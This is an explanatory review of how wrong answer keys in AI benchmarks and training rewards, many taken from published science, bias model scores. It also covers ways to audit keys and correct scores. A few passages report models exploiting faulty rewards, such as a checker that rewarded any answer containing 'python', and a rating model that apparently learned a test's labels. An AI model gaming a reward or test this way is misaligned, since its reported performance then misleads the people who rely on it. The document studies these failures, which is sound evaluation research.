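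The damage depends heavily on whether the errors have a pattern. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) flipped up to 30% of the rewards given to models learning mathematics. When they flipped rewards at random, training still pushed the model in the same direction on average, but the flips multiplied the strength of the push by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of rewards flipped. Random key errors shrink the gap between two models' scores on a yes/no test by the same factor. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, training no longer pushed the model in that direction.

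Each training step combines the effects of many questions, and at typical batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Scattered errors push in different directions and mostly cancel out, while errors with a common pattern accumulate. One experiment rewarded the model for its own most frequent answer, right or wrong. In the first batch, that answer was wrong for 76 of the questions analysed, but the training step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions. Wilson and colleagues expect this protection to fail for widely held misconceptions.

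*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and reached a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they sometimes lower final accuracy too. Errors a model can learn to exploit do more harm. In one experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

A key taken from literature that mostly reports positive results could allow a similar shortcut. In the earlier example, half the claims were true, and the key had "yes" for all of those and for 40% of the false ones. A model that always answered "yes" would earn the reward 70% of the time but be right only half the time.

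Training on a model's own mistakes is closer to the case of shared errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's wrong answers as the key. Gupta and Joshi report that when every answer in the key was wrong in this way, the score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, was 9 points lower.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers know the right answers and can measure the damage. With published findings, researchers could mistake the damage for progress, because training on a key with false findings would raise s and therefore the model's score on any test built from the same literature.

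### When the model knows better than the paper

A model that has read many papers may also be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose ten studies estimate the same effect without bias, each with a sampling variance of 0.04 on the scale of Cohen's d. Their average has a variance of 0.004, so a model that predicts this average has one-tenth the expected squared error against the truth of a model that copies a single study.

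If the key comes from one of the ten studies, the scores reverse. The model that copies that study has a measured error of zero, and the model that predicts the average has an error of 0.036. For a model that predicts the average, a high s would be a sign of failure, and it loses some marks for being right.

Wilson and colleagues showed that training on many examples can average out scattered errors, which makes it more plausible that a model can be more accurate than its key. The disputed MMLU questions are more direct evidence, because the answer all 12 models shared was nearly always right and the key wrong. But a test that treats its key as perfect can't show that a model is better than the key. Obradović makes the same point about medicine, where a conventional study can never show that a new test outperforms its reference.

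Averaging removes only the errors that differ from paper to paper. It leaves the inflation from selective publication, so a model also has to allow for unpublished studies to get closer to the truth. On the statin question, where even the pooled reviews disagree, a model that averages everything it has read could still give the key's answer, "yes".

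## Tests that ask models to predict or reproduce published results

A model that has learned what papers usually report has an advantage on any test whose answer key comes from papers. This helps more when the model predicts a result from a description of the methods, because it can do well by guessing what a journal would print. An agent that re-runs the experiment gets its own results, which may contradict the paper.

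### Choosing the real abstract

Each question in BrainBench (Luo et al., 2024) pairs a 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstract with a copy in which a neuroscientist changed the result, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The background and methods are the same in both, and the task is to pick the original.

The 171 human participants, who ranged from students to professors, read both versions and chose one. For the models, Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to each successive word, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on 200 questions, and the human experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers from people with the highest self-rated expertise on a question raised the human average to 66.2%.

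Memorisation probably does not explain why the models beat the experts. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have circulated as preprints before the training data ended. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch, without the test abstracts, also beat the experts.

Luo and colleagues think the models have learned patterns that link methods to results across neuroscience. A result gets a low perplexity if it resembles what earlier papers reported after similar experiments. Further training on neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022 improved one model's score by 3%. Questions that were hard for one model also tended to be hard for the others. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between two models but 0.15 between a model and the human experts, as one would expect if the models had learned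 from the same papers.

BrainBench measures how well a model's predictions match the published literature, and its answer key always matches what the papers reported. The score doesn't depend on whether the findings are true. If a brain region has no effect on some behaviour, "increases" and "decreases" are both wrong, but the model still has to choose one and gets a point for choosing the published one.

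A high score limits how many of the results can be flukes whose direction no one could have predicted. If a share x of the results were such flukes, even an ideal forecaster would get only half of those right and would score 1 − x/2 overall. The models averaged 81.4%, so at most about 37% of the results can be flukes of this kind. But many false findings are predictable, and the score doesn't limit those. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it shows what the field expects, a model that has learned the same expectation will pick the published version.

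The unchanged parts of the abstract may also contain hints, because the authors wrote the background after they knew the result. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences with the altered results, accuracy fell sharply. They take this as evidence that the models use information about the background and methods, but accuracy would also fall if the models had been relying on hints in the authors' framing.

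### Predicting results in the natural sciences

A test is much harder when there is no published abstract to recognise. For *SciPredict*, specialists wrote 405 questions from papers and preprints that appeared after the models' training data ended, all later than March 2025. Half are in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. The model reads a description of an experiment and its measurements, then predicts the outcome by picking an option, writing a description or giving a number. The project took 7,380 hours of expert time, about 18 per question. Reviewers checked the questions for clarity and completeness, but nobody repeated the experiments, so the answer key includes any false findings in the papers.

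Fifteen models, including the leading ones of late 2025, scored between 14% and 26% without web access. Human experts, answering questions in their own subfields, scored about 20%. Giving the models background facts chosen by specialists raised their scores by about 3 points on average.

Wrong keys can't explain scores this low. Even if 20% of the keyed answers were wrong and the models never repeated those errors, a model that scored 26% would have a true accuracy of only about 33%, so most of the missing points must come from questions the models really got wrong.

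The models' ratings of how predictable each outcome was also did not track their accuracy. People and models both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Human accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions people rated least feasible to about 80% on the most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. In BrainBench, models were more accurate when they were more confident, but Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the difference in perplexity, while the SciPredict models had to state theirs.

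If the experts matched 80% of the keyed answers on the questions they rated most predictable, at most about 20% of those answers can be wrong, unless the experts share the papers' mistakes. On the questions they rated least predictable, 5% accuracy could mean that the field doesn't yet understand the system or that many published results are flukes. An expert who recognises that a result is unpredictable is right in both cases, but that doesn't raise their accuracy score.

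Models scored much higher on a looser task in *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026). For each of 45 recent materials-science papers, they received the topic and research question and predicted the findings. GPT-5 then split the prediction and the paper's findings into separate claims and judged how well they matched. The score was F1, which combines the share of predicted claims that match the paper's with the share of the paper's claims that the model predicted. GPT-5.4 reached about 0.70 from the topic and question alone.

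This key probably contains too many positive results. GPT-5 also extracted the findings from the papers. Lew and colleagues designed the extraction procedure so that the results would answer the research question by rejecting a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. A model can therefore do well by predicting that the treatment works. In a second version of the task, the models also received the null hypothesis, which improved scores more than adding the experimental procedure did. The null hypothesis reveals much of the answer because it is the claim the researchers set out to reject. If a paper reports a benefit from a treatment that does nothing, a model that correctly predicts no effect contradicts the key.

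### Seventy survey experiments

A better answer key needs studies whose results are available whether or not they were positive. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on such a collection in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The final version, published by Ashokkumar and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants.

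In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, and everyone then answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of people with different backgrounds and had it estimate how each would respond with and without the message. They took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect and compared it with the effect in the real experiment.

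Three features make these experiments a better answer key than ordinary papers. Researchers preregistered all 70, recording their plans before seeing the data, which makes it harder to pick the outcome or subgroup that looks best. The archive includes studies that no journal had published, so journals' preference for positive results affects it less. The samples represent the US population, so a question about how Americans respond goes little further than the finding it is based on.

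The key is also fairly precise. In the 2024 version, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85. *Position* (2025), a review that defends using language models to simulate people, reports that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in effects after adjustment for measurement error, but this figure seems to be a correlation of 0.91, which would correspond to 83% of the variation. A rise from 0.85 to 0.91 after this adjustment would mean that sampling noise accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the measured effects, compared with half in the earlier example with 50 people per group.

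Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results of studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, so GPT-4 was not just recalling papers. In the paper's final version, correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online by that date. Several open-weight models also did well. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants.

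However, the predicted effects were too large, about twice the real ones according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the study. Correlation does not detect this kind of error. If three messages change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect, but a campaign that relied on the predictions would get half the benefit it expected.

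An answer key made from ordinary papers could have hidden this exaggeration. A model that doubles every effect would roughly match published estimates that are also about double the true size, as SCORE's replications suggest many are. The error is visible here because the study compares the model's predictions with estimates that went through much less selection. GPT-4 may have learned to exaggerate from published papers, but simulated people can also respond too strongly for other reasons, and this study can't separate these causes.

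The second archive contained 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many ways of changing the same behaviour or attitude, with 606 effects in total. Correlations were lower than for the 70 survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that interventions designed for the same purpose have similar effects, so sampling noise accounts for more of the difference between their measured effects. If the true effects had a quarter of the variance of those in the first archive and the noise stayed the same, equally good predictions would have a measured correlation of about 0.72 instead of 0.85.

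Ashokkumar and colleagues also assessed whether such predictions can identify effects that need replication. If a published effect is much larger than the predicted one, the study should be repeated. Because the prediction is used to check the published result, the correct answer has to come from a replication rather than from the paper.

The exaggeration matters a lot when predictions are used to flag papers. If a paper reports twice the true effect and the model also predicts twice the true effect, they agree, and nobody flags the paper. Halving the model's predictions first would expose the difference. But the size of the correction has to come from well-measured experiments like the 70 in the archive, because predictions compared with ordinary papers would seem to need little correction. According to Bickley, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using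 either alone, so at least some of their errors differ.

### Redoing the work

In other tests, an AI agent has to produce evidence rather than predict it. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns published studies of AI models into research questions. One task comes from a paper on how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears in a long input. The agent receives the question and the experimental scope, such as which data to use, but not the original design or conclusion. It then has to plan and run an experiment and report the result. The paper's answer is that accuracy follows a U-shape and is highest when the document is at the start or end.

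The answer key contains the findings of 30 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and ten from neighbouring areas. As in ProjectionBench, a language model splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's finding into claims and computes an F1 score. No agent, including those built on GPT-5, reached 50 out of 100, and scores for the same agent varied a lot between runs. Most failures came from poor planning or wrong conclusions rather than faulty code.

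Wang and colleagues chose these conferences partly because peer review and later scrutiny make the findings more trustworthy, but they don't estimate how many would hold up in a new experiment. If one of a paper's three claims is false, an agent that reports the two true claims and the opposite of the false one gets an F1 score of 67, even though it made no mistakes. The researchers track cases where a valid design that differs from the original leads to unmatched claims, and they say these are rare. An agent that scores below 50 probably loses more points to its own mistakes than to errors in the papers, but this could change as agents improve, because a better agent has more chances to be right when the paper is wrong.

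Despite its name, *ReplicationBench* tests reproduction, because agents analyse the original data, whereas in ReplicatorBench they collect new data. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) worked with the original researchers on 19 astrophysics papers to define its 107 tasks. An agent gets the data and a copy of the paper with the relevant results removed, and must write its own code. An easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the correct answer is 864,268. A hard one is to rebuild a method for calculating gravitational forces, which could take an expert weeks.

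The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 19.3%. Much stronger models have appeared since. The original researchers supplied their code and set a tolerance for each answer to allow for harmless differences between implementations, so the key should contain few misprints or results that nobody can reproduce. A high score would show that an agent can carry out a described analysis correctly, not that the conclusions about stars or black holes are true. If the original code has a bug, an agent that avoids it may give an answer outside the tolerance.

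### When the printed number is the right answer

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, the model's scores depend heavily on treating the published results as correct. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claims, papers and data of 180 studies from SCORE. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five times per study, with instructions to calculate the result from the data rather than copy it from the paper. It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. The average of its runs came within 0.05 of the published effect, in Cohen's d, for 24% of them, and it reached the paper's conclusion for 80%.

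For 82 of these studies, the researchers could also compare the model with human analysts, who had reanalysed the same claims for SCORE's robustness project.

| Agreement with the original paper | Model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

If the printed number is the correct answer, the model did better than the humans on the strict measure. But the humans could choose any defensible analysis and were not trying to recover that number, while the model had to test the specific claim using the paper and the data. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that the model may have agreed more closely because it stayed nearer to the paper's approach, not because it was more accurate. With only 82 studies, the 12-point difference could also be partly due to chance.

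The model's effect sizes also correlated more strongly with the published ones (0.46) than with the averages of the human reanalyses (0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero). Both sets of answers came from analyses of the same claims, so a model that scores well against one could score badly against the other.

Suppose five defensible analyses of a dataset give effects of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, and the published value is 0.45. A test that accepts answers within 0.05 of the published value would mark the other four wrong, including the middle one. If authors and journals prefer large effects, the published value will often come from the top of such a range. Similarly, when a paper's conclusion depends on the choice of analysis, "inconclusive" may be the best answer, but it counts as a disagreement with the paper.

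Direct copying seems to have had little influence. When the model received the abstract instead of the full paper, it still came within 0.05 of the published effect in 22% of studies. Prompts that encouraged it to support or challenge the claim changed the rate by only 4 percentage points. But an abstract still reveals the direction of the result, which could have influenced the model's choices more subtly.

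For some of the 180 studies, the original data were unavailable, so the model analysed data from a replication instead. It matched the published effect less often in these cases, as expected, because effects in replications are usually smaller. An agent that analyses the new data correctly should get a different number from the published one, and would be marked wrong if the key contained only the published number.

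Printed numbers can also differ from what a paper's own data and code produce. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model re-run the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%), counting those found in appendices. This count doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones, and some flags may be the model's own mistakes. But it is high enough that anyone building a reproduction test should run the original code first and not just copy numbers from the article.

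### When a failed threshold becomes a false hypothesis

Most of the answer keys discussed so far are likely to contain false findings marked as true. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a test where the main concern is true hypotheses marked as false. It contains about 96,000 hypotheses from three kinds of biological data. For each, a model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The label comes from one further result that the model doesn't see.

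| Hypothesis | The label is "true" if |
|---|---|
| A drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells | activity changes in that direction by a factor of more than 1.41, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 |
| A line of cancer cells depends on a gene | disabling the gene harms the cells beyond a set score, and the estimated probability of dependence is at least 50% |
| A genetic variant shifts a trait in a given direction | the direction matches and the p-value is below 0.00000005 |

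The key labels the hypothesis "false" for every other result, including results that are merely uncertain. The threshold for genetic variants is so strict because researchers test a huge number of them at once, but this strictness lowers statistical power. If a variant does affect a trait, and its true effect is 4.5 times the standard error in a particular study, the study has only about a 17% chance of passing the threshold. The key would therefore call a true hypothesis false in about five cases out of six. Doubling the number of participants raises the chance to about 82%, so the label would probably change even though the biology is the same.

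The drug experiments have a similar problem. If a drug truly raises a gene's activity by 35%, even a perfect measurement falls short of the required factor of 1.41, so the key lists the hypothesis that the drug raises it as false. A true rise of 50% is above the cutoff, but measurement error can easily push the observed value below it.

Igoe and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by stating in each hypothesis the rule they used to label it. They also removed results that technical faults seemed to dominate. With the rule stated, the question becomes whether a particular experiment will pass a set threshold, and the key is correct by definition. A good forecaster then has to consider the study's statistical power as well as whether the underlying claim is true. If a variant is 95% likely to matter and the study has a 17% chance of detecting it, the right forecast is about 16%, which has an expected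 Brier score of 0.14. A model that instead answers 95%, its estimate of the chance that the variant matters, has a worse expected score of 0.76.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not achieve significantly better Brier scores than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. They could still rank hypotheses, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737. Their main fault was stating probabilities that were too low.

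The balancing of the test may explain part of this. The researchers made half the hypotheses in each domain "true", although such results are much rarer in some of the source data. If only 5% of the original hypotheses had been "true", balancing would multiply the odds of every hypothesis by 19, so a probability of 20% that was correct for the original data would have to become 83%. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. Using the labels to adjust their probabilities afterwards brought their calibration close to that of models trained for the task.

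Igoe and colleagues trained an open model on these labels and reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.820. The model learned from the same thresholds that define the answer key, so part of its skill may be predicting which effects an experiment can detect. A biologist who reads its 16% as the probability that a gene variant matters could abandon a real effect that a larger study would detect.

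## Auditing a key and correcting the scores

A test builder who doubts an answer key can have experts check it and then rescore the models. Checking every answer is usually too expensive, but a random sample is enough to correct a score, as long as the experts also check questions where the model matched the key.

### How to run an audit

An audit starts with a random sample of questions from the whole test. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD, a test in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. They drew 200 of its 1,534 questions and found that the answer key had the wrong query for 68 of them, or 34%. Such errors are easy to overlook, and 47 of the 68 were still in the revised key that the BIRD team published in November 2025 after a review led by five doctoral students and engineers.

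Experts should work out their own answer before they see the key or any model's answer, because either could sway them. Zhou and colleagues' reviewers judged the key's query directly, which is quicker but makes a plausible mistake easier to accept. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), three lexicographers worked separately to decide which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, without knowing which sense was in the key. In a sentence about "the past week", all three chose the sense of any seven consecutive days, whereas the key had seven days starting on a Sunday. However, the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or software had found plausible, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the choices.

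Auditors also make mistakes, and mixing in questions with known answers shows how often. Guo had one annotator check ImageNet-Hard pictures from sources that nobody had relabelled, with each picture's label visible. On the control pictures, where the right answer was known, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never rejected a correct one, as might be expected of someone inclined to trust the label. The annotator judged 41% of the labels under audit wrong, and allowing for missed errors raises that to 57%. The 57% estimate is very uncertain because the controls included only 14 wrong labels.

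Auditors should decide how to settle disagreements before they start the review. In the BIRD audit, two doctoral students agreed on 86% of the queries they reviewed, and two professors decided the rest. Philippov and colleagues changed or kept a label only if two of the three lexicographers chose the same sense. They dropped the question if all three differed or if two thought it had no answer. Of 363 questions, 124 were unanimous, 183 had a two-to-one majority and 56 were dropped.

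Some questions will stay undecided, and the builder should publish them as a separate group, because leaving them out can make a result look more certain than it is. Guo's annotator could not decide on 60 of 200 ImageNet-A pictures. The share of wrong labels is 7% if all 60 labels are correct and 37% if all 60 are wrong. HLE-Verified has 689 undecided questions. A model that answers half of the 1,811 decided questions correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to 64% on the full test.

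### Correcting a score from a random sample

Each audited question has two marks. The keyed mark is 1 if the model's answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The true mark is 1 if the answer is actually correct and 0 if it is not. Then

corrected accuracy = A + mean of (true mark − keyed mark) over the audited questions

Suppose a model has an agreement score A of 0.60 on 2,000 questions, and experts audit a random sample of 200. They find 20 correct answers that the grader marked wrong and 6 wrong answers that the grader marked right. The mean difference is (20 − 6)/200 = 0.07, so the corrected accuracy is 0.67.

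The differences are +1 for 20 questions, −1 for 6 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.13 − 0.07², or about 0.125. The keyed marks have a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Treating the two parts as independent, which slightly overstates the uncertainty, the standard error is

√(0.24/2,000 + 0.125/200) = 0.027

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.72. Using only the experts' marks on the 200 questions and ignoring the other 1,800 would give a standard error of 0.033. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. Auditing 800 questions would reduce the standard error to 0.017.

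This estimate assumes only that the audited questions were drawn at random and that the experts are right. It works whether or not the model shares the key's mistakes, because the audit counts the cases in which it does. If the experts can't decide on another 10 questions, of which the grader marked 6 wrong and 4 right, the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.70 before allowing for sampling error.

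The same 200 audited questions can be used to correct the scores of many models, and the gap between two models is often easier to estimate than either score. When both models gave the same correct answer and were marked wrong, the correction raises both scores equally and leaves the gap unchanged. If the two models' corrections differ on only 8 of the 200 questions, the audit adds a standard error of about 0.014 to the gap, compared with 0.025 for a single score.

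### Checking only the failures

If experts check only the answers the key marked wrong, the corrected score can be too high, because they restore credit the model lost unfairly but don't remove credit it didn't deserve. In the example, they would find the 20 correct answers marked wrong but miss the 6 wrong answers marked right, and would report 0.70 instead of 0.67.

On a yes/no test, checking every answer marked wrong gives each model credit for every question with a wrong key. A model that contradicted the key gets its mark back, and a model that repeated the mistake keeps its mark because its answer isn't checked. The corrected score is therefore too high by s × e, where e is the key error rate and s is the chance that the model repeats a wrong key. If 20% of the keys are wrong, Model 1 from the earlier comparison, which repeats 10% of the errors, would score 84% when its true accuracy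 is 82%. Model 2, which repeats 60%, would score 80% when its true accuracy is 68%.

Guo rescored ImageNet-Hard, a test that takes about half its pictures from ImageNet. Human annotators had already relabelled those pictures, and Guo first accepted any class the annotators had found in a picture, as well as the original label. This raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%.

Guo then accepted only the classes that were really in the picture, leaving out the 13% of pictures that contained no ImageNet class. On this slightly smaller set, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the answers originally marked wrong, 26% were now correct. Of those originally marked correct, 13% were now wrong because they named objects that were not in the picture. The two changes nearly cancelled because more answers had originally been marked correct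 than wrong. No model in the top ten moved more than two places.

Scores on HLE rose much more after correction. Zhai and colleagues reviewed the entire test, not only the failures, and report average gains of 7 to 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained the most, rising from 24.9% to 36.4%. The seven models in the main comparison kept their order, except that one tie was broken, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

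The gains were larger on HLE partly because the models had received little undeserved credit that a correction could remove. On the questions whose wording or answer later changed, they had matched the original key only 8% to 20% of the time. HLE's builders had discarded questions on which earlier models matched the key, and written answers seldom match by chance. Most of Guo's classifiers, by contrast, had been trained on ImageNet's labels and could have learned the errors in them.

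The review procedure may also have raised HLE's scores, because the experts saw models' attempts at each question and the repair teams could draw on further model answers. Zhai and colleagues treated agreement among models as a reason to look again, not as proof, but when the correct answer was unclear, the repair teams were probably more likely to move towards the models' answer than away from it.

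*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a bigger jump on HLE's physics questions. In an audit run on 202 text-only questions, the grader rejected 98 of the model's answers. Reviewers blamed the benchmark for 86 of these rejections, the grader for 4 and the model for 8. Removing the 86 questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. All 104 questions with accepted answers stayed in the test, so removing any 86 of the 98 others, faulty or not, would have raised the share of accepted answers in that run from 51% to 90%. The 86 faults may all be real, but the corrected score also depends on how many of the 104 accepted answers matched a wrong key. A model could have memorised some wrong answers from the key, since most of HLE has been public since 2025.

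Smaller projects take the same shortcut and check only the answers that most models dispute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked a multiple-choice answer in the key only if at most one model had chosen it. It found two errors, but any wrong answer that several models had chosen went unchecked. In a study by Philippov and colleagues, lexicographers reviewed a label only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed it. They changed 211 of the 363 labels they reviewed, and 4,554 others went unreviewed. The researchers point out that every change moved the key towards a reading that at least one leading model preferred, which favours similar models.

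### Finding suspect questions from models' answers

Checking disputed questions finds errors efficiently, so several groups have built software that ranks questions by how suspicious they look. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that a wrong key usually makes a question fit poorly with the rest of the test, because models that do well on the other questions do badly on it.

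Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this idea precise. It describes the probability that a model matches the key on a question as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

- θ is the model's ability, estimated from all its answers.
- b is the question's difficulty.
- a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones.
- c is the floor, the probability for a very weak model.
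- d is the ceiling, the probability for a very strong one.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* fits each question twice, once with the ceiling d set to 1 and once with it set to 0. With d = 0, the curve falls as ability rises, so the strongest models match the key least often. If the falling curve fits better, the key is suspect. The study covered 114 models and about 21,000 questions. GPT-5.4, after weighing other models' arguments, judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, but people reviewed only some of the cases. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%.

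The method needs a large and varied panel of models. Precision among the top 100 questions was 98% with all 114 models but 71% with seven. The method can also flag a sound question that has a very tempting wrong option, if weak models guess at random and stronger ones choose that option. The models' answers alone don't show whether the key is wrong or the wrong option is just tempting, so the output is a list for experts to review.

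Known errors in a key also help to identify models that reproduce them. In the study, Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates other models' answers, matched the key on 78% of the comparisons where the key was wrong, against 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the test's labels or on data tuned to that kind of test.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a simpler statistic, the correlation between success on one question and success on the others. The researchers picked the 50 most suspicious questions from each test, and manual inspection confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. Their expert also found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed.

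With fewer models, other evidence is needed. Zhou and colleagues had four models write a query for each BIRD question and compared the results with those of the query in the answer key. They also checked the key's query itself, for example whether it returned a count when the question asked "how many". On the random sample, 81% of the queries their system flagged were wrong, and it caught 91% of the wrong ones. For a majority vote of the four models, the figures were 71% and 88%. The model calls for all 1,534 questions cost about $51.

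The detector's own error rates can then correct its estimate for a whole test:

key error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

On Spider, another database test, the system flagged 31.4% of the queries in the answer key. In a hand-checked sample, it caught 93% of the wrong queries and flagged 9% of the correct ones, so the estimated error rate of the key is (0.314 − 0.09)/(0.93 − 0.09), or about 27%.

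Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, audited questions using the probabilities that models give to each option. They replaced every option except the keyed one with the name of a city, which should make the question trivial, and flagged the questions that models still got wrong. Among 373 questions that experts had reviewed, 9 had flaws. The method flagged only two of these (22%) and no sound questions (100% precision). One likely reason it missed the others is that when the key is wrong, the swap also removes the right answer, and the keyed option may be the only sensible one left.

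All of these methods depend on some models disagreeing with the key. The item response study had to drop 1,685 questions on which every text-generating model gave the same answer. For most of these, the answer matched the key, and any wrong key among them went unnoticed. Four models that are each right 65% of the time would all be wrong on only 1.5% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 35% if they always erred together. Some tables in BIRD contradict each other, and Zhou and colleagues' system caught only 4 of the 7 resulting errors because all four models ran their queries on the same flawed data. A false finding that appears in many papers poses a similar problem, because the models were trained on those papers.

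A builder can still use the software without biasing the scores if they audit both the flagged questions and a random sample of the rest, then weight each group's average correction by that group's share of the test. Suppose the software flags 10% of the questions. If the average correction is +0.50 for these and −0.01 for the sample of the others, the total correction is 0.1 × 0.50 − 0.9 × 0.01 = +0.041. Auditing only the flagged questions would have missed the −0.009 from the others.

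### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

Latent-class methods estimate each judge's accuracy solely from how the judges agree with one another. A judge can be a model, a person or the key itself, and the true answer is a hidden, or "latent", category. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues trace this estimation problem to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene.

The simplest case has three judges answering yes/no questions. Suppose that each is equally accurate on true and false claims and that their errors are independent. Let p₁ be the accuracy of judge 1, and let x₁₂ be twice the share of questions on which judges 1 and 2 agree, minus 1. Then x₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and the same holds for the other pairs. Combining the three equations gives

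(2p₁ − 1)² = x₁₂ × x₁₃ / x₂₃

Suppose a key agrees with Model 1 on 74% of questions and with Model 2 on 71%, and the two models agree with each other on 78%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives x values of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56. For the key, 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36, whose square root is 0.6. This is twice the key's accuracy minus 1, so the key is 80% accurate. An accuracy of 20% would fit equally well, so we also have to assume that the key and the models do better than chance.

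The estimates go wrong when two judges make the same mistakes, because the formula treats their extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. The true accuracies are the same throughout the table. When the two models share errors, they agree on 90% of questions instead of 78%. When Model 1 shares errors with the key, those two agree on 84% instead of 74%.

| | Key | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
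| True accuracy | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Estimate if all errors are independent | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Estimate if the two models share errors | 75% | 98% | 92% |
| Estimate if Model 1 and the key share errors | 86% | 98% | 79% |

If Model 1 has learned the key's mistakes, the method makes Model 1 and the key look more accurate and Model 2, the independent judge, look less accurate. Adding more models trained on the same papers doesn't help, because they would outvote a more accurate judge.

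Zhou and colleagues use a latent-class model as one step of their system and reduce the problem of shared errors by mixing different kinds of evidence. Each of their 44 rules checks the query's results, the query's structure or the question's wording. Votes from rules of the same kind had an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.08 for rules of different kinds. They also tested the final system against hand-checked queries, which is the only way to learn whether the remaining shared errors matter.

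### When strong models disagree with the experts

As models improve, errors in the key will cause a larger share of their disagreements with it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) consists of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with definite answers. The researchers conclude that leading AI agents can accurately do the concrete calculations that research in the field requires. On a test like this, errors in the physicists' solutions could account for many of a strong model's apparent mistakes. If four of the 50 solutions were wrong and nobody rechecked them, a perfect model would score 92%.

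If the physicists rechecked only the solutions that a model contradicted, they would miss any wrong solution that the model matched. This bias would probably be small here, because the problems were unpublished, so a model could not have learned the mistakes in their solutions, and because separate mistakes in a long calculation seldom lead to the same wrong result. However, the agents were about as accurate without web search and the background papers. The researchers take this as a sign that the models have memorised much of the literature, which could still lead a model and a physicist to the same mistaken assumption.

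### Mistakes that expert review cannot repair

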